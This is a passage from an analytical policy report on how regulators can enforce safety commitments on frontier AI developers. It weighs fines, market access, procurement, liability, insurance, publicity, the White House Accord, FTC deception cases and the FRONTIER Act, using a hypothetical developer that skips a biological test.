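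The state laws are still useful to a regulator with stronger powers, because they require developers to publish frameworks, report incidents and, in Illinois, submit to audits. The European Commission, a large customer or an injured person's lawyer could use the resulting information in a dispute with much more money at stake.

### Leverage other than fines

#### Market access

Losing a market can cost a developer more than any fine. If the hypothetical developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, having to withdraw all its models there would cost it about $417 million a month, exceeding the maximum fine within two months. Its European customers would suffer too, which makes the threat less believable for a minor breach. Restricting one dangerous function, or one new model while older ones stay available, would be easier to carry out.

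#### Government purchasing

A government can refuse to buy from a developer that will not accept an audit. If government contracts bring in $400 million a year at a profit margin of 25%, losing them for a year would cost the developer $100 million in profit. That loss could deter the developer from skipping the test at an inspection rate of 80%. A buyer can also include a right to inspect in the contract, which avoids arguments over whether a statute grants one.

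Officials may misuse contracts to settle unrelated disputes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon as a warning about broad executive discretion. Purchasing conditions are safer if they are public, apply to every bidder and concern the safety commitment itself.

#### Liability and insurance

The three state laws do not let private citizens sue over violations. Injured people may still be able to sue under ordinary law, and the Illinois act expressly preserves existing remedies. New York's statute leaves developers free to argue that someone else caused the harm.

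Liability deters poorly when harm is unlikely. Suppose skipping the test gains a developer $40 million but adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $2 billion in damages. Its expected loss is $20 million, half of what it gains. A developer also cannot pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed its assets, a worse accident costs it nothing extra.

An insurer could improve on this by charging before any accident. An extra premium of $50 million a year for a developer without an audit would exceed the gain from one skipped test. But the insurer needs to estimate the risk, and there are few past AI accidents to learn from. It might exclude catastrophes from the policy, and then it would have no reason to check the tests that matter most. The Illinois act does not require developers to buy insurance.

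#### Publicity

Publishing a finding is inexpensive for a regulator and requires no new penalty. A bank choosing between two models may care more about an auditor's report that a developer skipped a test than about a $1 million fine against that developer. Publicity works best when readers can compare developers, which requires the audits to cover the same claims. The regulator also has to be right, because a false accusation can drive away customers whom a later correction won't bring back.

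#### The release restrictions of June 2026

The US government showed in June that it can restrict model releases even without a licensing law. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter post by a former White House adviser on AI, reports that the administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, over security fears. OpenAI then appeared to be releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of American companies, at the government's request. The Cato Institute calls export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models "de facto market bans".

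Both accounts are commentary by critics of the government's approach, and the newsletter's disclaimer that it does not speak for OpenAI suggests that its writer may have an interest in the outcome. Both report that the government restricted Anthropic's models, but the claim about GPT-5.6 is more tentative.

Developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so even a short delay is expensive. If a new model would bring in a quarter of the hypothetical developer's revenue, each month's delay costs it $417 million in sales, far more than any American fine.

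According to Hyperdimensional, however, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. A sanction encourages compliance only if complying makes the sanction less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government delays a release by a month, whether or not the developer ran the biological test. The expected cost is $208 million either way, so the threat gives the developer no reason to run the test. If running the test cut the chance of a delay to 10%, the developer would save $167 million on average, about four times what it gains by skipping the test. A published standard could therefore improve safety more than a harsher restriction would.

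### The White House Accord

The one-page accord that Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, including threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity, during training and use. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports.

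According to National Law Review, the accord creates no legal duty or penalty and names no agency to supervise it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no standards for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require companies to publish the reports. A developer could satisfy all four layers without running the biological test before a release, because the accord calls for no particular test.

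The layers could still help a regulator later, because an internal team and a board committee produce records, and a company that already has an auditor would find a legal audit requirement less disruptive. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

#### Treating a broken promise as deception

Some supporters argue that the government can already enforce the accord. The Cato Institute, which broadly approves of it, relays the argument that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its promises, because they are public. The FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It regards a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices.

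This would work best for specific claims. If the hypothetical developer told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls, and no auditor had, the FTC could compare the claim with the developer's contracts. A claim that the controls are "robust" is much harder to disprove, and the accord does not name anyone to decide what the word means. Promises are also difficult, because a company that meant to hire an auditor when it signed but later changed its mind may not have deceived anyone by signing.

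The sanction may also come late. For a first deception of this kind, the FTC can usually obtain an order but no civil penalty, and large penalties follow if the company breaks the order. Facebook's penalty came seven years after its order. A developer that expects to keep its gain from a first deception has little reason to fear the case against it.

The FTC must also want to bring the case. In July, it voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules could override state AI laws such as Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's profile of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which disputes the FTC's power to override them. The agency could still act against a developer, but the vote suggests that it has been at least as concerned about too much regulation as about too little.

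The deception route has two gaps that would remain even if officials were more willing to use it. It does not cover a new developer that never signed the accord, unless that company makes public promises of its own. It also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because the FTC can prove that a company broke a precise one. A law that sets minimum commitments for every large developer avoids both problems.

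### The FRONTIER Act after the elections

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt at such a law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Every large developer would need an annual compliance audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The hypothetical developer, with revenue of $20 billion, would fall into this top group if it had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years.

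The bill would also give the government a lawful version of the power it used in June. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify the order at a quick hearing if the developer demanded one. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on this ground.

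The maximum penalty for defying an order is $10 million a day, less than the $13.7 million a day earned by a model that brings in a quarter of the hypothetical developer's revenue. But wilful defiance would also be a crime, and managers are less likely to treat criminal liability as a business expense.

By September, the bill was still in the House committees to which it had been referred, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 3 November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little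 human involvement.

The biggest change concerns the states. The July text would have stopped them from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, and Trahan's summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The outline she released on 19 November would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not yet released the full text at the end of November.

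The bill looks very unlikely to pass in 2026. Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026) reported that three weeks remained for legislation after Thanksgiving, with the annual defence bill and government funding still to settle. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

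The new majorities improve its chances in the House but do not guarantee that it will become law. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take up to 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need Republican support. Losing Obernolte could therefore hurt its chances of becoming law. A developer negotiating with an American regulator does not yet face federal penalties, but it has to weigh the possibility of them.

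### Objections to heavy sanctions

Heavy sanctions may discourage candour. If one admission can cost $600 million, lawyers will tell staff to write less down, and managers will be slower to report incidents. This is a serious problem for a regulator that depends on the developer's records. Lower fines for self-reported breaches help, as does a separate, larger penalty for concealment. The state laws do little to distinguish concealment from other breaches. In California, the maximum penalty is $1 million whether a developer breaks its framework or fails to report an incident. A regulator should also treat a missing mandatory log as a breach in itself, so that staff cannot protect the company by keeping no records.

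The threat of sanctions can also reduce candour earlier, when a developer decides what to promise. A company that can be penalised for breaking its own framework has a reason to write an undemanding one. Minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would limit this, whereas California mostly requires developers to describe how they approach a list of subjects.

Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued at a December debate that conflicting state rules could lead some companies to leave states where compliance is too difficult, and that smaller businesses would suffer most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is about inconsistent rules more than the size of penalties, and it fits the frontier laws poorly because their heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue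 above $500 million.

According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, including its audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI also backs the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, though not the whole bill. This is good evidence that audits alone do not drive large developers out. It is much weaker evidence about heavy fines, since Illinois' maximum fine per violation is tiny next to these companies' revenue.

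Moving its headquarters wouldn't help a developer much either, because the EU's rules apply to models on its market wherever the company is based. To escape them, the developer would have to give up its customers in the EU. It might still delay releasing its newest models there, which would disadvantage those customers without changing the risk to the rest of the world.

The hardest objection is that regulators never use their heaviest sanctions. By early December, the European Commission had not fined any developer of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, although it had held the power to do so for only four months. A company that sees several breaches go without a fine will take the next threat less seriously, however high the legal maximum.

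More inspections would make smaller fines effective. At an inspection rate of 13.3%, the Commission would have to impose the full $600 million every time to deter the skipped test, and officials may be reluctant to fine a cooperative company the maximum for a first breach. If they inspected half of the major releases, a fine of $160 million would be enough, or 0.8% of the developer's revenue. If they inspected all 20, $80 million would be enough. Going from the current rate to all 20 would cost about $17 million more a year, at $1 million per inspection.
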